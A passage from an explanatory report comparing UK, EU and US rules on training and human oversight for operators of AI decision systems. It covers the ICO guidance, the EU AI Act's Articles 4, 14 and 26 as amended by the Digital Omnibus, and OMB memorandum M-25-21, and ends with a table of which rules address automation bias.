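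The ICO's final guidance on automated decisions had not appeared by mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO's *List of guidance in development* gave "Winter 2026" as the publication date. On 13 November, six weeks after the ICO became the Information Commission, its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming.

The statutory code that will follow should carry more weight. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) explains that courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, and the regulator will have to do so when it enforces the law. Until then, an employer could treat the draft's criteria as the best available guide to what the regulator expects, though the wording may change.

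### European Union: literacy now, oversight from 2027

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them at work. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026. The package changed one of the three articles that matter most to operators and postponed the other two.

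Article 4 of the EU AI Act concerns AI literacy and has applied since February 2025 to all AI systems, whatever their risk. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff who use AI. The compromise text of May 2026 weakens this duty. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, organisations must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee a specific level for each individual. An employer could probably comply by running a sensible course, even if some staff learned little from it.

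**Article 14** covers high-risk systems, such as many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, called "automation bias" in the article, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to decide on.

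Awareness is a modest goal, and training did not stop wrong advice from misleading the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial. A provider could meet the legal wording by putting a warning in the manual, unless regulators or technical standards require evidence that operators catch errors.

**Article 26** places a corresponding duty on deployers, who must assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to covering the working conditions that the experiments suggest are important. It does not mention time, though "support" could reasonably include it.

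The Omnibus delayed the part of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 26. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in recruitment, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the compromise text set a date of 2 August 2028. Deployers therefore have at least a year to test their training before the law requires it.

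### United States: rules for federal agencies

The main American requirements for operators bind only federal agencies. They come from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This applies whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by adding a reviewer. In Britain, by contrast, the rules on automated decisions do not apply when a person meaningfully reviews the decision.

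Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess their likely effects and monitor them afterwards. They must make sure operators have enough training to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, a way for people to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to put these practices in place or stop using the system, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

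M-24-10, the 2024 predecessor to the 2025 memorandum, was more specific about training. It told agencies to combat problems in how people and machines work together, such as automation bias.

### Which rules name the problem

| Rule | What it requires for operators | Names automation bias | Warns against human-like wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act, section 80 | Nothing on training | No | No |
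| UK: ICO draft chapters on involvement and safeguards | Suitable training, authority and access to the data | No | No |
| EU: AI Act, Article 4 | Measures to support AI literacy | No | No |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | A system whose limits and output they can understand | Yes | No |
| EU: AI Act, Article 26 | Competence, training, authority and support | No | No |
| US: M-25-21 | Training to interpret the output and manage risks | Not in its training duty | No |
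| ICO and Turing guidance of 2020 (not law) | Training on statistics, limits and biases | Yes | Yes |

These laws therefore contain no equivalent of the advice against human-like descriptions, nor do they address automation distrust. Article 14 covers only over-reliance on a system, so an employer could base a course on it without mentioning the harm of rejecting good advice.
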